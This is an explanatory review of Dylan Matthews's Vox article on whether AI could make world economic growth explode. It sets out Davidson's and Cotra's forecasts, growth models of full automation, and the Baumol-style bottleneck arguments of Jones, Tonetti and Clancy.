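# "How AI could explode the economy": Dylan Matthews's Vox survey of the case for and against AI-driven explosive growth

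## What the article asks and whom it draws on

*How AI could explode the economy* is an article by the journalist Dylan Matthews about whether artificial intelligence could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Vox published it in March 2024 in its Future Perfect section, with the subtitle "And how it could fizzle". The article cites figures "as of March 24" and appears in a feed archive from March 26, so it was published between those dates.

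The usual measure of the world economy is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. GWP has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, according to *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021). Matthews (March 2024) asks whether AI could raise that rate to 20 or 30 percent. He begins with people at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and elsewhere who think it could, and with a survey of growth models by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek. Their case rests on human-level AI, meaning AI that can do any economically useful task a person can do, with robots where needed. Matthews then turns to more doubtful economists, chiefly Benjamin Jones and David Autor, who point to work that machines might not take over or speed up. He concludes, in his headline and subtitle, that AI could explode the economy and that it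 could fizzle. On the arguments he gathers, much depends on how close work comes to being fully automated.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth compounds, so modest differences in the annual rate lead to very large differences in the size of an economy within a generation. An economy growing 30 percent a year doubles in about 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). For comparison, Matthews notes that the United States economy has grown 3.2 percent a year since the Second World War and 2.2 percent a year since 2000.

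| Annual growth | Where the rate comes from | Time to double | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | United States since 2000 | 32 years | 1.7 times |
| 3.2% | United States since the war | 22 years | 2.2 times |
| 20% | Lower end of Matthews's range | 3.8 years | 95 times |
| 30% | Upper end of Matthews's range | 2.6 years | 706 times |

Matthews writes that 25 years of explosive growth would make the world 1,000 times richer. The number comes from ten doublings, which multiply an economy by 1,024. But at 30 percent annual growth, an economy doubles only about nine and a half times in 25 years, which multiplies it by 706. Reaching 1,000 would take nearly 32 percent a year. This rounding error doesn't affect the argument. The gap between 20 and 30 percent growth is much wider, since an economy growing at 20 percent would be only 95 times larger after 25 years.

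In this literature, including the work by Davidson that Matthews relies on, "explosive growth" means growth in gross world product of 30 percent a year or more, about ten times the recent rate. Davidson illustrates the speed with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the pace. Mobile phones went from the first commercial model in 1983, which cost about $10,000 and needed ten hours to charge, to 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021. At ten times the pace, that would have taken four years. Davidson adds that such growth would not necessarily be good for anyone, since that depends on its effects on human welfare and the planet.

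Matthews speaks of growth per capita, whereas Davidson's threshold applies to total output. The growth rate of total output is roughly population growth plus growth in income per person. World population now grows by about 1 percent a year or less, so the distinction hardly matters at 30 percent growth, but it does matter at ordinary rates. The American figures of 3.2 and 2.2 percent look like growth of total output, since output per person in the United States has grown by only about 2 percent a year over the last 150 years, according to Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). Matthews's wording has some basis in the same report, because Davidson switches to output per person in an appendix when he explains his probabilities.

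### The people on each side

Three of the optimists worked at Open Philanthropy. David Roodman built a mathematical model of world output over the past 12,000 years, and it projected explosive growth within a few decades. Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI might become capable of transforming the economy. Tom Davidson compared Roodman's model with other ways of projecting growth and asked what growth theory implies if machines can replace workers.

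A fourth, Tamay Besiroglu, worked at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, and at MIT FutureTech. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which he wrote with his Epoch colleague Ege Erdil, examines three possible drivers of explosive growth and nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks. Matthews quotes Besiroglu from a "recent debate", apparently Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, against the economist Matt Clancy. Clancy conceded that growth has accelerated before, sometimes to double digits, and took this as a good reason to give a further acceleration some chance. But he pointed out that economists do not usually attribute any of those episodes, such as the rapid catch-up of the Asian tigers, to a sudden influx of intelligence.

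Trammell, then at Oxford, and Korinek, of the University of Virginia, supply the optimists with much of their growth theory.

The doubters include Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University who studies innovation, and David Autor, a labor economist at MIT. A different Jones, Charles "Chad" Jones of Stanford, also appears in the article, and his models of how ideas produce growth recur throughout the debate. The two Joneses and Philippe Aghion wrote a paper on AI and growth in 2017. Davidson uses it both to support the view that automation raises growth and to present the objection that a single essential task that nobody can automate could prevent an explosion.

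The two camps know each other's work well, but they still disagree enormously. Korinek, Trammell and Roodman reviewed drafts of Davidson's report in depth, and both Joneses sent comments. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, called the report balanced and thought-provoking. In a later interview with Cotra on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, the host Rob Wiblin described informed opinion as ranging from people who expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth to people who expect growth to peak at 1,000 percent a year or more.

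Cotra says the two camps disagree because each trusts a different stretch of history. Those who expect little change look at the leading economies since the nineteenth century, where growth stayed near 2 percent a year through electricity, television, computers and the internet. They think each new technology sustained growth without raising it. Those who expect an explosion look at 10,000 years, over which growth rose from perhaps 0.1 percent a year to 2 percent. Cotra, who counts herself in the faster camp, adds that each side also has an explanation for the other's mistake. The slower camp points to all the earlier revolutions that failed to show up in the statistics. The faster camp replies that the particular bottlenecks it examines might bring growth down from some extreme peak, but give no reason to expect a ceiling of 2 percent, or even 10.

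Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, employed Cotra, Davidson and Roodman and also supported Erdil and Besiroglu's review. In October 2025, Roush (2025) reported in *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing* that Matthews was leaving Vox after 12 years to join the organisation. According to Coefficient Giving's staff page *Dylan Matthews*, he started there in December 2025, 21 months after the article appeared, and works on grants for its Abundance and Growth Fund.

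### How likely Davidson thought it was

Matthews presents Davidson's reasoning but leaves out the odds Davidson attached to it. In 2021 Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at 10 percent or more. He got that figure by multiplying a chance of more than 30 percent that human-level AI would arrive early enough for growth to climb to 30 percent a year by 2100 by a chance of more than one third that explosive growth would follow if such AI arrived.

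He also gave a probability of at least 25 percent to nearly the opposite outcome, in which growth slows until the world economy doubles only about every 50 years. That is about 1.4 percent a year, less than half the present rate. Growth would slow because steady progress seems to have needed ever more researchers, and a population that grows more slowly will not supply them. Davidson's central estimates, which he called unstable, were around 25 percent for explosive growth and around 40 percent for stagnation, though a reader who knows him only from Matthews's article could think he expects an explosion.

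The appendix to the Davidson report shows where such numbers come from. There he divides the possibilities for output per person into four:

- a period of more than ten years, starting before 2100, with growth above 30 percent (about 30 percent likely)
- no explosion, but more than 20 years of growth above 5 percent (about 8 percent)
- growth that stays within its recent range (about 25 percent)
- growth near the bottom of that range or below it, under 1.5 percent a year (about 40 percent)

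The four probabilities don't add up to exactly 100 percent because of rounding. Davidson warns that on another day he might have put the chance of explosive growth as low as 15 percent or as high as 60.

Much of Davidson's estimate depends on when a "virtual worker" arrives, meaning AI that can do anything a top human worker could do remotely. He assumed that growth might then need a couple of decades to build up, which made 2080 the effective deadline for the virtual worker, though he suspected that an explosion would follow within years. To estimate the chance of a virtual worker by 2080, he gave 70 percent of the weight to Cotra's forecast and about 15 percent each to surveys of AI researchers and an earlier study of his own based on historical analogies. The surveys suggested a 45 percent chance and his own study 15 percent. Cotra's best guess was 70 percent, but Davidson leaned towards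 her cautious variant and used 50. The weighted result is about 44 percent, which he rounded to 45. If nearly all of his 30 percent for explosive growth depends on the virtual worker, he must have thought an explosion about two-thirds likely once such AI existed, twice the minimum in his published summary.

Davidson knew that economists expected much slower growth. In the most thorough survey he could find on growth to 2100, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth per person would average below 5 percent a year, and the mean forecast was 2.1 percent. He discounted the result somewhat because the respondents rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10, and the organisers had shown them growth data for the twentieth century only, with no mention of the longer acceleration or of AI. Those complaints are fair, but they do not show how the same experts would have answered with more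 information. Davidson was closer to the economists on timing, as he doubted that explosive growth would come within the following two decades.

### Cotra's dates

Cotra's forecasts were one reason Davidson's question mattered to Open Philanthropy. In a 2020 draft report, she forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, defined as AI that drives GWP to grow at roughly 20 to 30 percent a year, the same range Matthews asks about. She put the probability at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. Davidson wanted to know whether ordinary economic forecasting gave strong grounds for rejecting such high numbers, and concluded that it did not.

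Still, Cotra's odds are about three times Davidson's central estimate. Her definition already includes the effect on growth, so her 80 percent can be read as the probability of explosive or nearly explosive growth this century. Davidson was less confident that the technology would arrive, and he allowed for the possibility that growth would stay below 30 percent even if it did.

Cotra's figures are out of date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the 2020 report, says that by 2022 she had moved her median date forward to 2040, and that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. In the 80,000 Hours interview, which Wiblin recorded on October 20, 2025, she said that by the early 2030s there would probably be AI better than the best human experts at any task they can do remotely. She thought such systems might need only another year or two to control enough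 machinery to run the factories that make their chips, but she was very unsure how hard that would be. Cotra has since moved to METR, which evaluates AI systems.

Her most recent forecasts extend only months ahead. In August 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra scored her January predictions and found AI reaching milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. AI was well ahead of her forecast in mathematics and roughly on schedule in practical jobs such as organising a party, but it still could not plan a whole wedding. In the January post she had also given a 10 percent chance that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its pace of progress. She gave a 5 percent chance that AI would outdo the world's leading expert in every field by then, and thought it most likely that nothing so drastic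 would happen within the year. These forecasts concern what AI can do, and she attached no rate of economic growth to them, although in 2020 she had defined the AI she was forecasting by its effect on growth.

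## How AI could make growth speed up

Predicting how AI will affect growth requires a theory of what makes economies grow, as well as a forecast of what AI can do. Matthews gives three reasons to think AI could speed growth up, the same three that Davidson gave in 2021. Growth has sped up before, AI could restart the process that sped it up, and standard growth models produce much faster growth once machines can replace workers.

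### The historical record

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, collected estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and looked for a curve that fits them. In 1990 dollars, the series begins at $1.6 billion and ends at about $74 trillion. Exponential growth, meaning growth at a constant percentage rate, fits it badly, because the economy has tended to double faster the larger it became. Roodman got a close fit with a "power law", in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, Y:

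growth rate = c × Y^B

Here c and B are constants. In comments on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, which questions the historical argument, Roodman put B at about 0.55. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 percent, so each doubling takes about a third less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite period, as they do for any B above zero.

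Roodman added random shocks to the model, to allow for events such as the Black Death, and calculated when output would become infinite if the pattern continued from 2019. The median year was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Davidson used the same model to estimate when growth would first exceed 30 percent and got a median of 2043. Roodman's 2026 version of the work, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still has a median of 2047 for infinite output.

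Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops applying at some point, since real inventions take time to spread and resources can run out. When he added natural resources to a related model, output took off, depleted the resources and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy may be much less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the early figures are rough. The first multiplies an estimated four million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year, and the next is for 5,000 years later. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so for most of the period it covers, the series is essentially an estimate of population. Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog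 Cold Takes, rates the data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

The best data are recent, and they show the American economy growing at a steady rate for 150 years. World output has also grown more slowly since 1990 than Roodman's model would have projected from earlier history. His power-law curve implies growth of about 9 percent in 2026, judging by the values he gives for 2037 and 2046. The World Bank's *Navigating a Cloudy Outlook*, from June 2026, forecasts 2.5 percent, somewhat depressed by conflict in the Middle East. Davidson would trust the steady trend for the near future and give the longer acceleration more weight further out. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't explain why growth sped up or why it stopped accelerating.

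An earlier forecast of this kind failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected, apparently in jest, that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, as people had fewer children.

### The ideas feedback loop

Falling birth rates are also central to the best-known explanation of the historical pattern. According to this theory, some of people's ideas increase the food supply, and the extra food supports more people, who have more ideas. Davidson illustrates it with a population that needs 100 new ideas to double. A small population might take 3,000 years to find them. Once it has doubled, more people are looking, so the next 100 ideas might take 1,000 years, and the 100 after that might take 300.

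The loop is powerful because everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a plough. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4. In the next generation the economy can invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output ninefold, to 36.

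In about 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children even as their incomes rose. New ideas still made people richer but no longer led to more people, which broke the loop. The number of researchers kept growing, but ideas became harder to find, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On this account, growth should have stopped accelerating soon after 1880, as it did in the leading economies.

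AI could restore the loop by doing the work of the missing people. Better ideas would lead to better chips, better software and more wealth to spend on computers, which would allow more AI systems to run and find more ideas. Davidson adds that AI would have to replace people across nearly all the work of finding ideas and putting them to use, including running start-ups and improving factories. Otherwise the limited supply of people could still hold growth back.

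The economist Michael Kremer provided some evidence for the theory by comparing five regions that had developed in isolation from one another. Davidson reports that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match by luck is unlikely. But these are only five cases, and a region with good land and climate might have had both more people and better technology without one causing the other.

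Most papers on very long-run growth instead treat the Industrial Revolution as a one-off structural change. In a model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, for example, farming faces diminishing returns because land is limited. Once technology is good enough, firms find it profitable to switch to methods that need less land, and growth rises to a new level and stays there. Roodman's own results lend this view some support, because they suggest that a smooth feedback loop does not explain such a sharp break very well. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's projections. Similar tests put output in 1870 and 1913 above the 90th percentile.

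If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change, there is less historical reason to expect AI to speed up growth, although AI could bring another such change. Davidson thinks both processes mattered. He also considered whether growth stopped accelerating because ideas became harder to find, in which case AI would help less. In the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating despite this if population had kept rising with output. If those models are roughly right, falling birth rates are the better explanation.

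### Machines that replace workers

The argument from growth theory, which does not depend on ancient data, starts from the diminishing returns that normally limit what machines can do. In Matthews's example, a café with more espresso machines than baristas to operate them gains almost nothing from another machine.

The standard version of this idea is the Solow-Swan model, named after the economists Robert Solow and Trevor Swan. A common form of it is

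Y = K^a × (BL)^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of workers and B is technology that makes workers more productive. The exponent a is capital's share of income, about one third. If the number of workers and their technology stay the same, doubling the capital raises output by only 26 percent. An economy that saves a constant share of its income therefore adds less and less to its capital in percentage terms. In the long run, output per person grows only as fast as B, and the model doesn't explain what makes B grow.

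Now suppose that machines can do all the work, including the work of making more machines. Extra capital no longer has to wait for extra workers, and once people contribute a negligible part of output, the model reduces to

Y = AK

where A is the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. If people save a share s of output and invest it, capital grows by sAK a year, and the growth rate is s × A. With saving of 25 percent and A at 0.4, the economy grows 10 percent a year. This ignores depreciation, and if 5 percent of machines wore out each year, growth would be 5 percent.

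Growth of 10 percent a year is very fast, but it is constant. It accelerates only if A rises too, a step Matthews skips. If A rose by 2 percent a year, growth would take about half a century to climb from 10 to 30 percent. For growth to reach 30 percent immediately at the same saving rate, A would have to be 1.2, which means machines would produce more than their own value every year. Whether full automation leads to explosive growth therefore depends on how productive the machines are and how quickly they improve.

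Machines do not have to match people perfectly for this to work. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes a result from the economist William Nordhaus that depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When the elasticity is below one, the scarcer input limits output, and growth settles at the smaller of s × A and the growth rate of B. When it is above one, growth settles at the larger. If s × A is 10 percent and B grows by 2 percent, an increase in the elasticity from below one to above one raises growth from 2 to 10 percent. Most estimates for today's economy put the elasticity below one.

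### Land and other fixed resources

Even an economy full of robots needs land, energy and minerals. In September 2025 Trammell and Korinek revised their survey and gave this limit more attention. If resources receive a fixed share of income and their supply cannot grow, growth settles at

g = gA / (1 − capital share)

where gA is now the growth rate of technology for the whole economy. The formula comes from a loop: technology raises output, some of the extra output becomes capital, and the capital raises output again. The larger capital's share, the more of each gain passes into the next round. Natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income, so automating all labor could raise capital's share from about 33 percent to about 95 percent. With technology improving by 1 percent a year, growth would rise from 1.5 percent to 20 percent.

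This is a huge increase, but growth would then stay at 20 percent, short of explosive growth. The result also depends heavily on the share that goes to resources. Growth would reach only 10 percent if that share were 10 percent, and 50 percent if it were 2 percent. An older model by the economist Robin Hanson gives 4.3 percent growth before robots become cheap enough to replace people and 45 percent afterwards. It assumes the cost of effective capital halves every two years, roughly as computing costs have.

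A stricter limit applies if machines cannot substitute for resources well enough. Resources then take a growing share of income, and capital eventually stops driving growth. Trammell and Korinek think this unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight. But if energy use rose in step with output at 30 percent a year, it would increase 5,000-fold in about 32 years. Explosive growth could therefore last a few decades before reaching this limit, or longer if the economy used energy more efficiently.

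### What the Trammell and Korinek survey supports

Matthews draws on the October 2023 version of the survey, which ends with a table of 25 scenarios. Trammell and Korinek borrow two terms for the most extreme ones from Aghion and the two Joneses. In a Type I explosion the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion output becomes infinite at a finite date, as it does in Roodman's model. A recount of the table gives these results:

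| Effect of AI on growth | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type I explosion | 5 | Machines replace workers perfectly and keep improving |
| Type II explosion | 4 | Machines substitute well for workers in production and also contribute to research |
| Higher but constant growth rate | 11 | Machines replace workers and keep improving, but land is limited |
| No increase in the growth rate | 5 | Robots can make goods, but making robots still takes people |

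Growth increases in 20 of the 25 scenarios, but it keeps accelerating in only nine. All four Type II explosions involve faster discovery or learning, and four of the five Type I explosions come from automating production. In one of the five scenarios without an increase, growth slows because AI makes innovations so easy to copy that companies have less reason to invest in them.

The survey therefore gives Matthews good support for the claim that AI could raise growth, but weaker support for the claim that growth could explode. The counts are not probabilities, because the scenarios overlap and reflect what economists chose to model. The categories also don't match Davidson's threshold of 30 percent. Constant growth of 45 percent would count as explosive, while a Type I explosion could take decades to reach the threshold.

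In the 2025 revision, published 18 months after Matthews's article, Trammell and Korinek put more emphasis on production. They now find that automating production alone would robustly raise growth by a large amount. Automating research would add to the acceleration but might not produce it alone. Five of the 12 rows in a new table cover automated production, and growth rises in all five. In three of them the growth rate increases exponentially, and in the two with limited resources it settles at a higher constant level.

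These results assume that inventors shift from making workers more productive to making machines more productive, which is the rise in A that Matthews leaves out. According to Trammell and Korinek, inventors have reason to shift because improving machines is usually the better investment once workers no longer limit output. They also argue that full automation does not require a sudden breakthrough. If robots that can do all work can be built at some fixed cost, and wages keep rising, the robots will eventually cost firms less than people do.

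### Wages and the labor share

Matthews says demand for human labor would fall to zero under full automation. The models support a narrower claim, that the labor share, the part of total income paid as wages, would fall towards zero. Wages could still rise. If output per person grew a thousandfold while the labor share fell from 60 percent to 0.6 percent, average pay would increase tenfold.

In the 2023 table, the labor share falls to zero in 11 scenarios. Wages rise in four of those, settle at a low level in three, stay the same in one and fall to zero in three. Most of the models assume that everyone who wants a job finds one at the going wage, so they project wages but not unemployment. Trammell and Korinek note that unemployment could become widespread if wages fell far enough.

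The effect on wages depends mainly on how closely machines can imitate workers and whether resources are limited. The table below covers cases in which the labor share falls to zero and new technology mainly improves machines.

| How well machines replace workers | Resources | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Well, but imperfectly | No limit | Rise quickly |
| Perfectly | No limit | Stagnate |
| Well, but imperfectly | 5 percent of income | Rise if the elasticity of substitution is below 20 |
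| Perfectly | 5 percent of income | Fall to zero |

If machines are imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise because a vast supply of machines makes even people's slight differences from them valuable. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. Newcomers with different skills raise the total wages of the existing population, though they can lower pay in the jobs they do best. If the newcomers have exactly the same skills, wages return to their old level once investment has caught up with the larger workforce. Limited land makes matters worse, because people and robots then compete for a fixed supply.

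The elasticity of 20 comes from the formula in the 2025 revision, which sets the threshold at one divided by the resource share. That threshold is high, since today's elasticity is probably below one. But human-level AI would come much closer to being a perfect substitute for human labor than any earlier machine.

Better robots can also lower wages even when land is not scarce. Suppose robots work alone in some industries and people work with equipment in others. As the robots improve, investors move capital to the industries that use them, leaving workers with less equipment. Wages then rise only if the technology that helps workers improves fast enough. If capital receives one third of income in the industries that employ people, that technology has to improve more than half as fast as the robots.

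All these models assume that someone will buy or invest whatever the machines produce. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas imagines an economy of fish and coconuts in which that assumption fails. If machines take over only the fishing, workers move to the coconut groves and total output rises. If machines take over both, workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners want only 200 units in total, so the economy could shrink even though the machines could produce 10,000. This result depends on the owners wanting nothing more, including new products or further investment.

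## How work that stays human could hold growth down

Economic models produce explosive growth most easily when machines can do everything, including research. Benjamin Jones and the other doubters in Matthews's article ask what would happen if machines did most things extremely well but people still had to do the rest. Their answer builds on the economist William Baumol's 1967 argument that slowly improving work comes to dominate an economy and sets its growth rate.

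### Baumol's cost disease

Coey (2025) explains the argument with an economy that makes only houses and code. Suppose it has 100 workers, each of whom can build one house or write one unit of code a year, and people want one unit of code with every house, so half the workers build and half write code. Then coders' productivity doubles, and later doubles again, while builders' productivity stays the same. Fewer coders can now supply enough code, so the others become builders.

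| Code per coder | Builders | Coders | Houses, each with its code | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | |
| 2 | 67 | 33 | 67 | 33% |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 8 | 89 | 11 | 89 | 11% |
| 16 | 94 | 6 | 94 | 6% |

Coders end up 16 times as productive, but the economy produces only 88 percent more. The economy can never produce more than 100 houses a year, however productive coders become, so growth falls towards zero.

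The name "cost disease" comes from the rising price of work that doesn't get faster. Construction firms have to match coders' pay or lose their staff, even though builders work no faster than before. After four doublings of coding productivity, a house that once cost as much as one unit of code costs as much as 16, and the share of income people spend on houses has risen from half to 94 percent.

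Fixed proportions are an extreme case, but spending also shifts toward the more expensive good whenever the elasticity of substitution between the two goods is below one. If the elasticity were above one, people would buy so much of the cheap good that its share of spending would grow.

Matthews supports the argument with American productivity figures by industry for 1950 to 2018, from a study he does not name, and with Benjamin Jones's comparison of computing and restaurants. Computing has improved 10^17-fold per dollar, while a restaurant works much as it did in 1950. Yet households spend many times more on restaurant meals than on computers and software, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*.

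Other official data show similar gaps between industries. The table uses American statistics from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. Productivity here means total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labor and capital.

| Industry | Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | 1987–2017 | 12.8% |
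| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 3.3% |
| Software and other publishing | 1987–2017 | 1.8% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 1.7% |
| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.7% |
| All private business | 1950–2023 | 1.2% |

Over 30 years, the computer industry became about 47 times as productive, and retail trade 1.7 times as productive. But computers' share of income in private business fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. Jones and Tonetti take this as evidence that the elasticity is below one, since computers became so cheap that people spend less on them in total even though they use far more computing.

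In their 2017 paper, Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's argument to AI, including AI that does research.

### What unlimited free work would be worth

A short formula shows how strongly the remaining human work could limit output. Suppose output, Y, depends on many tasks, and e is the elasticity of substitution between them:

Y^(−k) = a₁Y₁^(−k) + a₂Y₂^(−k) + …, where k = (1 − e)/e

Each a is a constant showing how much a task matters. With e below one, k is positive, so if machines could do a task in unlimited amounts, its term would shrink to zero. Each term's share of the sum equals the task's share of total income. If the free tasks had a share s, the remaining terms add up to 1 − s of the old total, and output rises by a factor of

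(1 − s)^(−e/(1 − e))

| Share of output that becomes free | e = 0.2 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.5% more output | 0.9% | 2% |
| One third | 11% | 19% | 50% |
| One half | 19% | 35% | 100% |

The results depend heavily on e. If e is 0.75, making a third of the economy free would more than triple output, and the gain grows without limit as e approaches one.

Charles Jones has used this reasoning to argue that AI's effects will arrive slowly. In his May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he says that unlimited free software would make Americans just 2 percent richer, because software is 2 percent of GDP (a country's annual output). That matches an elasticity of 0.5. His essay of the same name appeared that summer in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. According to a summary by the journal's managing editor on the blog Conversable Economist (2026),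 AI that replaces all cognitive labor, worth 50 percent of inputs, raises GDP by 19 percent, which matches an elasticity of 0.2.

The two figures therefore aren't comparable. At an elasticity of 0.2, free software would add only half a percent to output, and at 0.5, free cognitive work would double it. A gain of 19 percent would also fit a share of one third and an elasticity of 0.3, the values in Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 paper (they give the result as 18 percent). In their January slides, they used an elasticity of 0.5 and got 50 percent.

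Jones and Tonetti defend a low elasticity of substitution between tasks by citing studies of how easily capital replaces labor. The preferred estimate in one review of those studies is 0.3, and more recent studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because those studies also capture machines taking over new tasks. This is a reasonable argument for a value below one, but the gain from automating cognitive work still varies several-fold across the range it leaves.

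The formula also leaves out what displaced workers do next. Suppose cognitive workers earn half of all wages, or one third of GDP, and machines replace them. If they all move into the remaining human jobs and do them equally well, the number of people in those jobs doubles. Output then rises by 48 percent instead of 19 at an elasticity of 0.3, and doubles at 0.5. Either gain would be large but would happen only once. Spread over ten years, a 48 percent rise is about 4 percent a year.

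### Jones and Tonetti's slow and fast futures

Whether such gains continue depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. To measure the past pace, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. Across private business, the automated share of tasks rose from about one third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, as machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Yet capital received only 42 percent of income in 2023, so more than half went to people doing the 19 percent of tasks that remained human.

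Jones and Tonetti then combined these estimates with official data on output, wages and capital. Assuming that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labor costs first, they estimated that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the ones they already did, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower.

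That percentage is shaky. It falls to 57 with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 with 0.5, implying that productivity would have declined without automation. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, Balsinde puts automation's contribution at around half. The weakest point is ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation. If the true pace was half that, the minimum gap between machines and people would drop from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and the evidence that automation drove most growth would largely disappear.

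To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a version of the ideas feedback loop in which better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They assume people improve at their own tasks by only 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by introspection. They run the model once with machines improving at their past rate across private business, and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

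| | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' annual lead over people | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite around 2060 |

In the slow scenario, AI hardly changes growth within a working lifetime. In the fast scenario, growth passes 30 percent a year before 2060, so one of the best-known models of bottlenecks can also produce explosive growth. But the fast scenario starts from twice the normal American growth rate, and Jones and Tonetti regard both scenarios as extremes.

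The explosion would not happen if people always had to do some essential tasks. If 3 percent of tasks always needed people, growth would eventually fall to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. But in the slow scenario this would make no visible difference for 75 years, so no one could tell from growth statistics over that period which future the economy was heading for.

The long-run results also changed between versions. In January, with an elasticity of 0.5, the central case ended in infinite income after about 178 years. In March, with 0.3, the corresponding slow scenario levelled off at 19 percent growth a year. The formula behind that number is

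long-run growth = Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, set at 1 percent, and Φ measures the strength of the feedback loop. Jones and Tonetti put Φ at 0.95. At 0.90, growth would settle at 9 percent, and above one it would explode. Small errors in the data can therefore decide between fast growth and an explosion. The slow scenario's forecasts for the next few decades have been steadier. Jones and Tonetti's earlier draft had income 19 percent above trend in 2060, against 13 percent in March.

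### How fast the bottlenecks could disappear

Clancy defended a similar view against Besiroglu in their 2023 Asterisk debate. Suppose inventing new technology involves many essential tasks, and machines take over 1 percent of them each year. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, which each get about 1 percent more workers. If inventions also become 1 percent harder every year, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2 percent, much as it did in the twentieth century. For growth to explode, machines would have to take over tasks much faster, or all of them.

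Besiroglu agreed that an explosion probably needs accelerating or full automation, but expected AI to provide it. Earlier machines each automated a small part of production, and firms had to reorganise around them at great expense. AI that can do whatever a person can could take over many tasks at once with fewer changes. He thought the computing power needed to automate 90 percent of tasks would arrive no more than a few decades after the power needed for the first 20 percent. Even if people still did a quarter of tasks, he argued, output could rise 10- or 100-fold.

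The weak-link formula supports only part of that claim. Suppose people do all tasks at first, every task matters equally, and machines then do three quarters of them for free. If everyone moves to the remaining quarter, output rises by a factor of 4^(1/(1 − e)), where e is the elasticity. That factor is 16 at an elasticity of 0.5 but only about 7 at 0.3. A tenfold gain requires an elasticity of at least 0.4, and a hundredfold gain about 0.7. Even a sevenfold increase within ten years would mean growth of 22 percent a year, which is inside the range Matthews asks about. The newsletter Faster, Please! describes such a surge as a level effect, a one-time rise in output that leaves long-run growth unchanged.

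Clancy replied that "a billion little bottlenecks" would keep automation from happening so quickly. Crops need time to grow, and drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress. Some jobs are hard to learn from existing data, many professions require a licence, and audiences still pay to see live performers. In politics and advertising, rivals could use AI against each other without producing anything more. Clancy expected these bottlenecks together to prevent an explosion, though he did not think any one of them would do so alone.

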